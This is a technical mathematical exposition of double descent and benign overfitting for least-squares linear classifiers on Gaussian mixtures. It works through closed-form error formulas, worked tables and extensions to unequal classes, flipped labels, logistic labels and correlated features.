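$$1+\rho^2 = \left(1+\frac{1}{\alpha s^2}\right)\times\begin{cases}\dfrac{\alpha}{\alpha-1} & \text{for } \alpha>1,\\[2ex] \dfrac{1}{1-\alpha} & \text{for } \alpha<1.\end{cases}$$

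The first factor is ρ² for the nearest mean classifier. In the symmetric setting, this classifier's weights are the average of the $a_i$, which equals μ plus noise of squared length d/n = 1/α, so its ρ² is $1/(\alpha s^2)$. It has no threshold, and its error falls with every added sample. The second factor is how much inverting the estimated covariance matrix multiplies ρ². It is always greater than 1 and is infinite at α = 1.

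On this data, then, least squares is worse than the nearest mean rule at every sample ratio, in line with the comparison on 37steps.

Statisticians knew the upper branch long before anyone discussed double descent. Dičiūnas and Raudys (2000), in *Generalization Error of Randomized Linear Zero Empirical Error Classifier*, credit Sitgreaves with deriving the first exact formula for the expected error of Fisher's discriminant in 1961. That formula was very hard to evaluate, and they credit Deev and Raudys with two simple ones in the early 1970s. Raudys (1998), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality and Small Sample Properties of Classifiers*, gives an approximation with one factor for the inexact class means and another for the inexact covariance matrix. In terms of s and α, these are the two factors above for α > 1.

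Raudys's worked example has 100 features, 200 training examples per class and a best possible error of 3%, so α = 4 and s = 1.88. The features are correlated, but this affects the error of Fisher's discriminant only through the distance between the classes, measured in units of the noise. Raudys's approximation and the closed form both give an error of 0.0577. Kini and Thrampoulidis believed their formula for the Gaussian mixture was new. The part of their formula below the threshold, which turns the old learning curve into double descent, has no counterpart in Raudys's.

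### Working the case s = 2

Kini and Thrampoulidis plot their curves but don't tabulate them, so the values below come from setting s = 2 in the formula. The best possible error is Q(2) = 0.023.

| Sample ratio α | Signal part m | Squared length of v | ρ² | Test error | Nearest mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 2.9 | 0.155 | 0.143 |
| 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 1.6 | 0.108 | 0.068 |
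| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 2.0 | 0.124 | 0.051 |
| 0.9 | 0.39 | 1.8 | 11.8 | 0.288 | 0.038 |
| 1 | 0.40 | infinite | infinite | 0.5 | 0.037 |
| 1.1 | 0.40 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 0.293 | 0.036 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.25 | 0.091 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.046 | 0.026 |

The row for α = 0.5 is easy to check by hand. The numerator of ρ² is 1 + 0.25 · 4 = 2 and the denominator is 4 · 0.5 · 0.5 = 1, so ρ² = 2. The argument of Q is 2/√3 = 1.155, so the error is 0.124. At α = 2, ρ² = 5/4 and the argument is 2/1.5 = 1.333, so the error is 0.091.

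Between α = 0.31 and α = 0.9, the signal part grows by about 40%, which alone would improve the classifier, but the squared length of v grows fifteenfold.

Calculus gives the position of the dip exactly, a step that goes beyond the paper. Below the threshold the error is lowest where $(1+\alpha s^2)/(\alpha(1-\alpha))$ is smallest. Its derivative is zero when $s^2\alpha^2 + 2\alpha - 1 = 0$, so

$$\alpha_{\min} = \frac{\sqrt{1+s^2}-1}{s^2}.$$

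At that point the error simplifies to $Q(\sqrt{1+s^2}-1)$. For s = 2, $\alpha_{\min}$ is 0.309 and the error is Q(1.236) = 0.108. Equating this with the upper branch shows where the curve returns to the same level after the peak:

$$\alpha_{\text{return}} = 1 + \frac{1+s^2}{2\left(1+\sqrt{1+s^2}\right)},$$

which is 1.77 for s = 2. With 1,000 features, 309 samples therefore give the same error as 1,773. Someone with 1,500 samples has an error of 0.143 and would do better to throw away all but 309 of them, though switching to the nearest mean rule would be better still.

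A stronger signal moves the dip to the left and the return point to the right. For s = 1, the dip is at α = 0.41, with an error of 0.34, and the curve returns to that level at α = 1.41. For s = 3, the dip is at 0.24, with an error of 0.015, and the return is at 2.20. Well-separated classes thus have the widest range of sample sizes over which the error is higher than at the dip, despite the additional data. A few examples are enough to find a good direction for these classes, so the noise from the inverse can then raise the error more. For very weak signals, the dip is near α = 1/2 and the return is at about 1.25, but the error there is close to one half.

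### Simulations with 500 examples

The formula describes infinitely large problems, but it closely matches simulations that Kini and Thrampoulidis ran with 500 examples. They varied the number of features the classifier could use, for total signal strengths of 1, 2 and 5 and for two rules about how much signal each feature carries.

In the plots, the training classification error reaches zero before the number of features d reaches n, but the test error still peaks at d = n, where the training square loss first reaches zero.

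In *The Role of Regularization in Classification of High-dimensional Noisy Gaussian Mixture*, Mignacco, Krzakala and colleagues (2020) analysed ridge regression and other regularised classifiers on a mixture of two Gaussians in the same limit. They also found the interpolation peak when regularisation is weak.

All of this evidence concerns Gaussian data. The simulated examples come from the same distribution that the theory assumes, so they test whether the asymptotic formula is accurate at 500 examples, not whether it holds for real data. Formulas for Gaussian inputs often remain accurate for other distributions, a pattern known as Gaussian universality. However, *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures* (2024) shows that universality can fail even when the Gaussian mixture is extended only to classes built from linear combinations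 of random factors.

### Adding features instead of samples

Plotting test error against the number of features requires an assumption about how much signal each new feature contributes. Kini and Thrampoulidis assume there are D features with total signal strength r, and that the classifier uses only the first d. The signal strength s in the formula is then the part of r contained in those d features. *A model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification* (Deng, Kammoun and Thrampoulidis, 2020) uses the same set-up for the logistic loss.

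Under the linear rule every feature contributes equally, so $s^2 = r^2 d/D$. The formula becomes unusually simple in this case. Writing $c = r^2 n/D$, the square of the argument of Q is

$$\frac{c^2}{1+c}\cdot\frac dn\left(1-\frac dn\right)\ \text{ for } d<n,\qquad \frac{c^2}{1+c}\left(\frac dn-1\right)\ \text{ for } d>n.$$

A larger value means a lower error. The first expression is largest at d = n/2, for any signal strength. The second keeps growing with d and exceeds the first's maximum once d passes 1.25n. So when all features are equally useful, using all of them is best if D is more than 1.25n. The simulations had D = 5n, and for r = 2 the formula then gives an error of 0.383 at d = n/2, 0.5 at d = n and 0.117 with all the features.

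For d < n, the squared test error on the same problem equals $1/\big((1+s^2)(1-d/n)\big)$. With r = 2 and D = 5n, it rises from 1 with no features to 1.43 at d = n/2, where the classification error reaches its first minimum. The first dip of the double descent curve therefore appears in the classification error but not in the squared error. For r = 5, both errors dip.

Kini and Thrampoulidis use the linear rule to show that more data can hurt at a fixed model size. Their plot is for data from a logistic model, but the closed form gives the same ordering for two Gaussian classes. For r = 2 and a classifier that uses half of the D features, the error is 0.233 with n = D/5 examples, 0.310 with twice as many and 0.314 with three times as many. The second training set is just below the threshold and the third just above it.

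The polynomial rule has diminishing returns. It sets $s^2 = r^2\big(1-(1+d/n)^{-\gamma}\big)$, so early features carry most of the signal and γ controls how fast the later ones fade. Kini and Thrampoulidis plot the case γ = 2. The error then has a second minimum beyond the peak and rises again after it, because late features add almost nothing but noise. These are the positions and depths of the two minima, calculated from the formula:

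| Total signal r | First minimum at d/n | Error there | Second minimum at d/n | Error there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.342 | 2.8 | 0.350 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.161 | 3.7 | 0.117 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.004 | 6.7 | 0.00003 |

With the weakest signal, the best classifier has about a third as many features as examples and does not interpolate. With the two stronger signals, the best classifier interpolates. Kini and Thrampoulidis report from their curves that, for Gaussian classes, the lowest error lies beyond the interpolation threshold only if the signal is strong enough. In their logistic data under the same rule, the lowest error lies before the threshold at all three signal strengths.

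Test error depends on the order in which features are added as well as their number. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2020) proves an exact formula for the squared error of minimum-norm regression with Gaussian features, valid at any finite n and d. Its example has 40 samples, 100 features, squared weights that sum to 1, and noise with variance 0.04. If features are added in random order, the error rises from 1.04 with no features to infinity around 40, then falls to 0.67 with all 100. If the most useful features are added first, with squared weights proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, the error still peaks at 40, but by the formula it is about 0.12 with the best 14 features. Interpolating with all the features is therefore the better strategy when we can't tell which ones are useful.

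At the other extreme, the first few features carry the whole signal and the rest are noise. The signal strength s is then constant as d grows, so the error starts near Q(s) and rises until d = n. For d > n, Wang and Thrampoulidis ran simulations with 100 examples and s² equal to 3, 5, 8 and 10, and found that the error falls to a minimum and then rises again. Since fixing s makes the feature curve a mirror image of the learning curve, the minimum should be at $d = n/\alpha_{\min} = n(1+\sqrt{1+s^2})$. For n = 100, that is 300 features when s² = 3 and about 430 when s² = 10.

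Wang and Thrampoulidis also prove finite-sample upper bounds on the error that hold with high probability. When s² is larger than d/n, the exponent in their bound grows like s² and improves as d/n increases. When s² is smaller, the exponent grows like $s^4 n/d$, so each additional noise feature weakens the bound. The closed form has the same two regimes far beyond the threshold, where the square of the argument of Q is close to s² when d/n is much smaller than s² and close to $s^4 n/d$ when d/n is much larger.

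## How do unequal classes and noisy labels change the formula?

The closed form for two balanced Gaussian clouds also holds for unequal classes if the clouds are centred at μ and −μ and the score has no intercept. Training then depends only on the product of each input with its label, and the distribution of that product is the same for any class proportions. Kini and Thrampoulidis therefore state their formula for arbitrary class probabilities.

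But such a classifier ignores how common each class is. If 80% of patients are healthy, a borderline case is probably healthy, but the boundary still lies halfway between the clouds. Adding a constant b, called the intercept, to the score lets the boundary move, and class sizes then enter the formula.

### Fitting the intercept

Let a share π of the examples be positive. Negative examples follow a standard normal distribution centred at the origin, and positive examples follow the same distribution shifted by a distance Δ along a unit vector e. With balanced classes, the signal strength s is Δ/2. Centring one class at the origin loses no generality, because the intercept b can absorb any shift of the whole data set. The penalty applies only to w so that b remains free to do this.

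As in the balanced case, split the weights into a signal part m along e and an orthogonal part v. Let $p_i$ be 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one, so that $y_i = 2p_i - 1$, and let $h_i$ be the noise along e. The orthogonal part has to supply the leftover

$$t_i = y_i - b - m(\Delta p_i + h_i) = (2 - m\Delta)p_i - 1 - b - mh_i .$$

The best intercept makes the average leftover zero, which gives $b = 2\pi - 1 - \pi m\Delta$. Only the variance remains:

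$$T(m) = \pi(1-\pi)(2-m\Delta)^2 + m^2 .$$

Above the threshold, a random subspace again removes a fraction 1/α of the squared leftover whatever m is, so least squares minimises T(m). With $D = 1 + \pi(1-\pi)\Delta^2$, the solution for α > 1 is

$$m = \frac{2\pi(1-\pi)\Delta}{D},\qquad b = \frac{2\pi-1-\pi(1-\pi)\Delta^2}{D},\qquad \|v\|^2 = \frac{4\pi(1-\pi)}{D(\alpha-1)} .$$

The factor $4\pi(1-\pi)/D$ is the minimum of T, and $1/(\alpha-1)$ is the inverse Wishart trace. Barnfield and colleagues derive the same m and b for a classifier that averages the tokens of a sequence and whose inputs have this form. Thrampoulidis, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2020), in *Theoretical Insights Into Multiclass Classification*, prove a theorem for any number of classes, and its two-class case gives all three quantities.

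Both results are for α > 1, but the argument carries over to the other side. Below the threshold, v can fit any leftover at a squared length of $T(m)\,\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, and the minimum-norm interpolator minimises this plus $m^2$. The intercept costs no length, so it still cancels the average leftover. Writing $E = 1+\alpha\pi(1-\pi)\Delta^2$, the result for α < 1 is

$$m = \frac{2\alpha\pi(1-\pi)\Delta}{E},\qquad b = \frac{2\pi-1-\alpha\pi(1-\pi)\Delta^2}{E},$$

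$$\|v\|^2 = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{4\pi(1-\pi)\left(1+\alpha^2\pi(1-\pi)\Delta^2\right)}{E^2} .$$

The ratio ρ of orthogonal noise to signal has a simpler form. Let $u^2 = \pi(1-\pi)\Delta^2$, the variance that the difference between the class means adds along e. Then ρ² is exactly the balanced expression with u in place of s:

$$\rho^2 = \frac{1+u^2}{u^2(\alpha-1)}\ \text{ for } \alpha>1,\qquad \rho^2 = \frac{1+\alpha^2u^2}{u^2\,\alpha(1-\alpha)}\ \text{ for } \alpha<1 .$$

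Unequal classes therefore affect the direction of the weights in the same way as a weaker signal does. With a 20% minority, u is 0.4Δ instead of 0.5Δ.

### The error of each class

The score is zero, on average over the orthogonal noise, where the coordinate along e equals θ = −b/m. The formulas for m and b give

$$\theta = \frac\Delta2 + \frac{1-2\pi}{2\pi(1-\pi)\Delta}\ \text{ for } \alpha>1,$$

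and for α < 1 the second term is divided by α. The boundary moves away from the larger class, by an amount that does not depend on the sample size above the threshold. The test error adds up the missed positives and the false alarms:

$$\pi\,Q\!\left(\frac{\Delta-\theta}{\sqrt{1+\rho^2}}\right) + (1-\pi)\,Q\!\left(\frac{\theta}{\sqrt{1+\rho^2}}\right).$$

At π = 1/2, θ and u both equal Δ/2. The two terms then have the same argument, and their sum is the balanced formula, $Q(s/\sqrt{1+\rho^2})$ with s = Δ/2.

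At α = 1, ρ is infinite while θ and Δ are finite, so each class has an error of one half. With unequal classes, this is worse than always guessing the larger class, which gives an error equal to the smaller of π and 1 − π. The table uses π = 0.2 and Δ = 2, so always guessing the larger class gives an error of 0.2. The last column uses the fitted weights with the best intercept for them.

| Sample ratio α | Boundary θ | Missed positives | False alarms | Test error | Error with best intercept |
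|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.4 | 0.974 | 0.008 | 0.201 | 0.200 |
| 0.5 | 2.88 | 0.620 | 0.158 | 0.251 | 0.198 |
| 0.9 | 2.04 | 0.503 | 0.348 | 0.379 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 1.94 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.200 |
| 1.1 | 1.94 | 0.495 | 0.354 | 0.382 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 1.94 | 0.487 | 0.152 | 0.219 | 0.183 |
| 4 | 1.94 | 0.482 | 0.077 | 0.158 | 0.154 |
| 10 | 1.94 | 0.478 | 0.044 | 0.131 | 0.130 |
| unlimited | 1.94 | 0.475 | 0.026 | 0.116 | 0.112 |

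The learning curve in this example has no first dip. With very few samples, the boundary is so far out that the classifier almost always predicts the larger class, and the error starts at 0.2. The error then rises until the threshold, and the classifier has a lower error than always guessing that class only above α ≈ 2.3. A stronger signal restores the dip, and at Δ = 4 the error falls to 0.097 near α = 0.37 before it rises.

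The peak nearly disappears in the last column. For weights with noise ratio ρ, the best boundary is at $\Delta/2 + (1+\rho^2)\log\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}/\Delta$. This boundary moves outward without limit as ρ grows, so when the score is useless, the classifier makes the constant guess. Above the threshold, the least-squares boundary does not depend on ρ. Most of the extra error near α = 1 therefore comes from combining noisy weights with an intercept that does not adjust for their noise.

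### A misplaced boundary with unlimited data

As α goes to infinity, ρ goes to zero and the weights point exactly along e. The error in the example is then 0.2 · Q(0.0625) + 0.8 · Q(1.9375) = 0.116. The best possible error is 0.112, because the best boundary for clean weights is at

$$\theta^* = \frac\Delta2 + \frac1\Delta\log\frac{1-\pi}{\pi},$$

which is 1.69 here, and 0.2 · Q(0.307) + 0.8 · Q(1.693) = 0.112. This is the point where the two classes are equally likely, given the input. Least squares puts the boundary at 1.94 instead and misses 47.5% of the positives, against 37.9% for the best rule.

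With unlimited data, least squares finds the straight line closest to the average label at each input. That average is an S-shaped curve from −1 to +1 that crosses zero at θ*. When the classes are balanced, the symmetry of the curve makes the line cross zero at the same place. When they are unbalanced, most of the data lie on one side of θ*, and the best-fitting line crosses zero elsewhere.

The gap is small for mild imbalance and large for severe imbalance. With 5% positives and Δ = 2, the least-squares boundary is at 5.74, far beyond the centre of the positive cloud, so the classifier predicts "negative" for almost every input. Its error is 0.050, the same as always guessing "negative". The best boundary, at 2.47, finds about a third of the positives and has an error of 0.040.

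Changing the intercept after the fit or weighting the examples can help when classes are unequal. *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (2015) analyses regularised classifiers with an adjustable constant in the intercept, and the best rule uses the logarithm of the ratio of class probabilities. Thrampoulidis and colleagues weight each class by the inverse of its frequency. In their simulations with nine classes of unequal size, unweighted least squares was most accurate on the largest classes, and weighting gave the most even errors across classes.

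### Flipped labels

Now the clouds are again balanced at ±μ and there is no intercept, but each training label is flipped with probability ε. El Firdoussi and Seddik (2024), in *High-dimensional Learning with Noisy Labels*, find that training a ridge classifier on these labels multiplies the signal part by 1 − 2ε. The labels still have size 1, so the share of their variance that the signal no longer explains becomes noise.

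In the ridgeless limit above the threshold, their result multiplies the clean value of ρ² by

$$\frac{1+4\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)s^2}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2} .$$

For s = 2 and ε = 0.1 the factor is 3.8. The test error on correctly labelled data rises from 0.091 to 0.202 at α = 2, from 0.046 to 0.107 at α = 4, and only from 0.026 to 0.037 at α = 20. Symmetric flips do not increase this error in the limit of unlimited data, because ρ² still goes to zero as α grows. The factor is larger for strong signals because they have very little noise when the labels are clean.

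Akhtiamov, Ghane and Hassibi (2023), in *Regularized Linear Regression for Binary Classification*, show how interpolation produces this noise when d exceeds n. Their simplified training objective has a target score of size 1 − 2ε along the class means. A separate term, which represents the attempt to fit the wrong labels, has a target score of $2\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}$ along a random direction. These targets are the mean and standard deviation of a variable that equals −1 with probability ε and +1 otherwise. For ε = 0.1 they are 0.8 and 0.6, so a small share of wrong labels creates a large random target.

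If positive and negative labels flip at different rates, one can correct the loss so that its average over the flips equals the loss on clean labels. For the square loss, this means replacing the labels with ones of larger magnitude. In one experiment, El Firdoussi and Seddik flip 40% of positives and 30% of negatives, and the corrected labels are about +3.7 and −3. The correction restores the full signal part, and with 5,000 examples and 50 features the classifier behaves almost as if the labels were clean. With 1,000 features, the larger labels also inflate the orthogonal noise, and the accuracy is poor. An unbiased estimator can therefore be a bad choice when α is moderate.

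### Labels from a logistic model

In the cloud model, the class is drawn first and then the input. Kini and Thrampoulidis also solve a model in which the input x is drawn first, from a single round Gaussian cloud. It then gets the label +1 with probability $1/(1+e^{-x\cdot\eta})$, where η is a fixed vector of length r. The label is nearly random near the plane $x\cdot\eta=0$ and nearly certain far from it.

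Let s be the length of the part of η that belongs to features the classifier uses, so s = r if it uses all of them. Let H be a standard normal variable, and define

$$\nu = 2\,\mathbb E\!\left[\frac{e^{-rH}}{(1+e^{-rH})^2}\right],\qquad k = s\nu .$$

The number k is the correlation between the label and the input's coordinate along the signal. In terms of α, the signal part and the orthogonal noise are

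$$m = \begin{cases}k\\ \alpha k\end{cases}\qquad \|v\|^2 = \begin{cases}\dfrac{1-k^2}{\alpha-1} & \text{for } \alpha>1,\\[2ex] \dfrac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\left(1-\alpha(2-\alpha)k^2\right) & \text{for } \alpha<1.\end{cases}$$

The test error converges to the probability that $\rho H + GY$ is negative, where ρ = ‖v‖/m as before, G is a new input's coordinate along the signal, Y is that input's label, and H is independent of both G and Y. At α = 1, ρ is infinite and the error is one half, as with the clouds.

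The derivation follows the same steps. For a given m, the residual has variance $1 - 2mk + m^2$, which is smallest at m = k, where it equals $1-k^2$. Below the threshold, the solution also minimizes the length of the weight vector, which shrinks m to αk.

With logistic labels, a stronger signal helps much less than in the cloud model, where the residual variance $1/(1+s^2)$ goes to zero as $s$ grows. Here $k$ can never exceed $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$ (π is the circle constant), so the residual variance never falls below 0.36. Even when the inputs determine the labels, a linear score cannot match them, because an input far from the boundary has the same label as one close to it on the same side.

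Kini and Thrampoulidis explain this by how much information each example carries. In the cloud model, each input is a noisy copy of ±μ, and a longer μ makes every copy clearer. In the logistic model, the distribution of the inputs doesn't depend on the signal strength r. As r grows, each label approaches the sign of $x\cdot\eta$, so each example gives a single bit about η.

At s = 5 and α = 2, the cloud formula gives an error of 0.0002 and the logistic formula gives about 0.25. Part of the logistic error is unavoidable, since the best possible classifier for these labels has an error of 0.105. But even with an infinitely strong signal, where a perfect classifier exists, the logistic error at α = 2 is $\arctan(\rho)/\pi \approx 0.21$, with ρ² = 0.57.

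Simple averaging always beats least squares on balanced Gaussian clouds, but Thrampoulidis and colleagues prove that least squares does better with logistic labels once there are enough data. For two classes, their condition reduces to α > 1/k², a threshold of about 5.9 for s = 1 and 1.8 for s = 5. With averaging, the whole label acts as noise in the directions perpendicular to the signal, whereas least squares first removes the part of the label that the signal explains.

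### The regression formula

The best-known formula of this kind is for ordinary regression. Hastie and colleagues take labels $y = x\cdot\beta + \varepsilon$, where the noise ε is independent of x and has variance σ². The features are independent with mean zero and variance one, and need not be Gaussian. The squared test error beyond the unavoidable σ² converges to

$$R = \begin{cases}\dfrac{\sigma^2}{\alpha-1} & \text{for } \alpha>1,\\[2ex] \|\beta\|^2(1-\alpha) + \sigma^2\,\dfrac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} & \text{for } \alpha<1.\end{cases}$$

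The terms with σ² are the variance, and the term with $\|\beta\|^2$ is the bias. Nakkiran's curve is the case where β has length 1.

The logistic classifier follows the same formula exactly, with $\|\beta\|^2 = k^2$ and $\sigma^2 = 1-k^2$. Unlike the noise in the regression model, its label noise depends on the input, but only through the coordinate along the signal. So in the perpendicular directions it acts like ordinary regression noise, as it does for the clouds.

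Classification does not pay for every term, however. Below the threshold, projecting β onto the span of the training inputs shortens the signal part from ‖β‖ to α‖β‖ and adds a perpendicular part of squared length $\alpha(1-\alpha)\|\beta\|^2$. The bias term is the sum of the squared shortfall, $(1-\alpha)^2\|\beta\|^2$, and this perpendicular part. The shortfall alone does not change the sign of any score. The test error depends only on

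$$\rho^2 = \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha} + \frac{\sigma^2}{\|\beta\|^2\,\alpha(1-\alpha)}\quad\text{for } \alpha<1,$$

in which the first term comes from the perpendicular part of the bias and the second from the variance.

Noisy labels change the shape of the learning curve. Hastie and colleagues show that the regression error dips below the threshold only if $\|\beta\|^2$ is larger than σ². For logistic labels with s = 1, $\|\beta\|^2$ is 0.17 and σ² is 0.83, so the squared error rises from the first sample until the threshold. The classification error starts at one half, falls until α is slightly above 1/2, and then climbs back to one half. It falls at first because a few samples give the weights a slightly useful direction, even though their predictions have a larger squared error than always predicting zero.

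The Gaussian clouds have the same variance term as the regression formula above the threshold, with $\sigma^2 = 1/(1+s^2)$, but they do not follow that formula below the threshold. Their inputs have variance $1+s^2$ along μ and 1 in every other direction, so a short weight vector along μ explains much of the variation in the labels. At s = 2 and α = 1/2, the isotropic formula with the same β and σ² gives a signal part of 0.2 and ρ² = 6. The true values for the clouds are 0.33 and 2.

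## What happens when the features are correlated?

The formulas so far assume noise of equal strength in every direction, but real features are usually correlated, as neighbouring pixels are. Let each class be a Gaussian cloud centred at μ or −μ, with covariance matrix Σ. Rotating the axes to follow the eigenvectors of Σ removes the correlations and gives the features unequal variances $\ell_1 \ge \dots \ge \ell_d$, the eigenvalues of Σ. The rotation changes neither the scores nor the length of w, so we can work in these coordinates.

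Above the threshold, ordinary least squares gives the same scores however we rescale the features, so the old closed form still holds with $s^2 = \sum_j \mu_j^2/\ell_j$. Below the threshold, the unequal variances matter because the classifier is the interpolating weight vector with the smallest norm, and rescaling a feature changes which vector that is. A feature with a large variance can fit the labels with a small weight, so the classifier relies on it more.

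### A fixed-point equation

With d > n, column j of X is $\sqrt{\ell_j}\,z_j$, where $z_j$ holds n independent standard normal numbers. Hence $XX^\top = \sum_j \ell_j z_jz_j^\top$. Multiplying by the inverse and taking the trace gives

$$n = \sum_{j=1}^d \ell_j\, z_j^\top (XX^\top)^{-1} z_j .$$

A standard identity turns each term into $\ell_jq_j/(1+\ell_jq_j)$, where $q_j$ is the same quadratic form with feature j left out of the matrix. For large n, $q_j$ is close to the trace of $(XX^\top)^{-1}$, which no single feature changes much. If we call this common value 1/ω, the equation becomes

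$$\sum_{j=1}^d \frac{\ell_j}{\ell_j+\omega} = n .$$

The left side falls from d to zero as ω grows, so there is exactly one positive solution. When all variances equal 1, the solution is ω = (1 − α)/α, the reciprocal of the inverse Wishart trace. The number ω acts like a ridge penalty, although the training objective contains none. The fit uses directions with variance far above ω almost fully and directions with variance far below ω hardly at all.

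For regression, Hastie and colleagues prove that the squared test error follows from ω. They write the equation in terms of $c_0 = \alpha/\omega$. Let $\beta_j$ be the true weights, let σ² be the variance of the label noise, and define

$$D = \frac1n\sum_j\left(\frac{\ell_j}{\ell_j+\omega}\right)^2 .$$

The squared test error beyond σ² is then approximately

$$\frac{1}{1-D}\left[\sum_j \ell_j\beta_j^2\left(\frac{\omega}{\ell_j+\omega}\right)^2 + \sigma^2 D\right].$$

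The first sum is the error from the signal that the fit misses, and $\sigma^2D/(1-D)$ is the error from fitting noise. The theorem requires features that are linear combinations of independent variables, eigenvalues bounded above and away from zero, and a ratio $d/n$ away from 1. It bounds the approximation error at finite $n$ by a term that shrinks like $n^{-1/7}$.

For classification, Loureiro, Sicuro and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Generalised Linear Models*, derive fixed-point equations for any finite number of Gaussian classes, each with its own mean and covariance, and for any convex loss and penalty within mild conditions. They assume the proportional limit, positive definite covariances with bounded eigenvalues, means of bounded length, and a unique solution to their equations. For the square loss, two balanced classes at ±μ with the same covariance, and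 a vanishing penalty, the equations reduce to the same condition on ω, and the test error is

$$Q\!\left(A\sqrt{\frac{1-D}{B+D}}\right),\qquad A=\sum_j\frac{\mu_j^2}{\ell_j+\omega},\qquad B=\sum_j\frac{\ell_j\mu_j^2}{(\ell_j+\omega)^2}.$$

The signal part of the weights is proportional to $\mu_j/(\ell_j+\omega)$ in direction j, whereas the best classifier uses $\mu_j/\ell_j$. A measures the size of the average score, B the spread from the signal part, and D the orthogonal noise. With equal variances, A = αs², B = α²s² and D = α, which recovers the closed form below the threshold.

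### Two eigenvalues, solved by hand

Take 500 training examples and 1,000 features, of which 100 have variance 1 and 900 have variance 0.1. The equation for ω is

$$\frac{100}{1+\omega}+\frac{90}{0.1+\omega}=500,$$

or $500\omega^2+360\omega-50=0$, whose positive root is ω = 0.119. The strong directions then contribute 89 to the sum and the weak ones 411. Adding up the squares gives D = 0.534.

In the table, the whole signal lies in either the strong or the weak directions. Its strength is s = 2 in both cases, so the best possible error is 0.023. The last column is for regression without label noise, where the labels have variance 1.

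| Signal lies in | A | B | Test error of classifier | Squared test error of regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong directions | 3.57 | 3.19 | 0.103 | 0.02 |
| Weak directions | 1.83 | 0.83 | 0.143 | 0.63 |
| All variances equal | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.124 | 0.50 |

Placing the signal in the strong directions improves both tasks, but regression gains much more.

Loureiro and colleagues' theory agreed with simulations on data with 1,000 dimensions and two variances. They also applied it to two image collections, MNIST (odd against even handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothes against accessories), using the measured means and covariances. The predicted errors of a penalised logistic classifier were close to the measured ones. A later theorem, in *A Novel Gaussian Min-Max Theorem and its Applications* (2024), also gives the exact error when the two classes have different covariances, with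 one Q term for each class.

### When fitting the noise costs little

Benign overfitting means that a model fits noisy training labels exactly and still predicts almost as well as the best possible rule. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) identified when this happens for minimum-norm regression. The model has to fit the noise using directions in which the features vary little, and there must be far more of these directions than training examples.

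Two quantities count how many directions effectively remain after the k strongest:

$$r_k = \frac{\sum_{j>k}\ell_j}{\ell_{k+1}},\qquad R_k = \frac{\left(\sum_{j>k}\ell_j\right)^2}{\sum_{j>k}\ell_j^2}.$$

Both equal d − k if the remaining variances are all the same, and both are smaller if a few of them dominate. Let k* be the smallest k for which $r_k$ is at least a constant times n. Overfitting is benign if, as n grows,

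$$\frac{r_0}{n}\to0,\qquad \frac{k^*}{n}\to 0,\qquad \frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\to0 .$$

The last two conditions come from the formula for D. Each of the k* strong directions adds at most 1/n to D. In the many weak directions, $\ell_j$ is much smaller than ω, so the fixed-point equation gives $\omega \approx \sum_{j>k^*}\ell_j/n$, and together these directions add about $n/R_{k^*}$ to D. The noise term is therefore roughly $\sigma^2(k^*/n + n/R_{k^*})$. The condition on $r_0$ keeps ω small compared with the largest variance, so the fit does not shrink a signal in the top directions to nothing.

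For a classifier, suppose that n = 500, that ten directions have variance 1 and contain a signal of strength s = 2, and that N weak directions share a total variance of 5. The training set has 10% of its labels flipped. With a share ε of flipped labels, the D under the square root's fraction line becomes

$$D\left[1+\frac{4\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}(1+A)^2\right].$$

| Weak directions N | Noise cost as a multiple of σ² | Test error on correct labels |
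|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 0.028 |
| 490 | infinite | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.203 |
| 5,000 | 0.13 | 0.058 |
| 50,000 | 0.030 | 0.031 |

In the last three rows, the classifier fits all 500 labels exactly, including the roughly 50 wrong ones. With 50,000 weak directions, it is nearly as good as the ten-feature classifier, which does not interpolate. The weights that fit the wrong labels are still present but spread over so many directions that a new input is almost perpendicular to them.

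Hastie and colleagues describe a regression problem in which such a spectrum arises naturally. Every observed feature is a noisy mixture of the same few hidden factors, so each new feature adds information about them. The variance along the factor directions grows with the number of features, while the variance in all other directions stays at 1. Beyond the threshold, the error falls steadily, and the best model has the most features.

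Many spectra do not meet the conditions, including those whose variances decay like $1/j^a$ for some a > 1. Approximating the sums by integrals gives D = 1 − 1/a, so noise adds (a − 1)σ² to the error for every large n. With a = 2, interpolation doubles the unavoidable error, and more data does not reduce it. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022) called this middle case, in which the excess error tends to a positive constant, "tempered". Overfitting is catastrophic if the error grows without limit. In the paper's experiments, deep networks of the kind used in practice showed tempered overfitting.

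Bartlett and colleagues' conditions are for regression with the Euclidean length of w. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) extends them to other measures of length. With these other measures, according to *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026), benign overfitting can behave very differently on Gaussian and non-Gaussian data, even for the interpolator with the smallest sum of absolute weights.

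Tsigler, Chamon and colleagues (2025) extend the theory to classification with two clusters and flipped labels in *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution*. When no labels are flipped and the signal is large enough, the minimum-norm classifier uses nearly the ideal weights $\mu_j/\ell_j$ in the strong directions and weights proportional to $\mu_j$ in the weak ones, which matches the formula $\mu_j/(\ell_j+\omega)$. If the clusters are very far apart, the conditions for benign overfitting are the same as in regression. The proof doesn't require Gaussian clusters, but it does require their covariance to have a tail of high effective rank. For flipped labels, they prove an upper bound on the error but no matching lower bound, so the classifier could do better than their bound.

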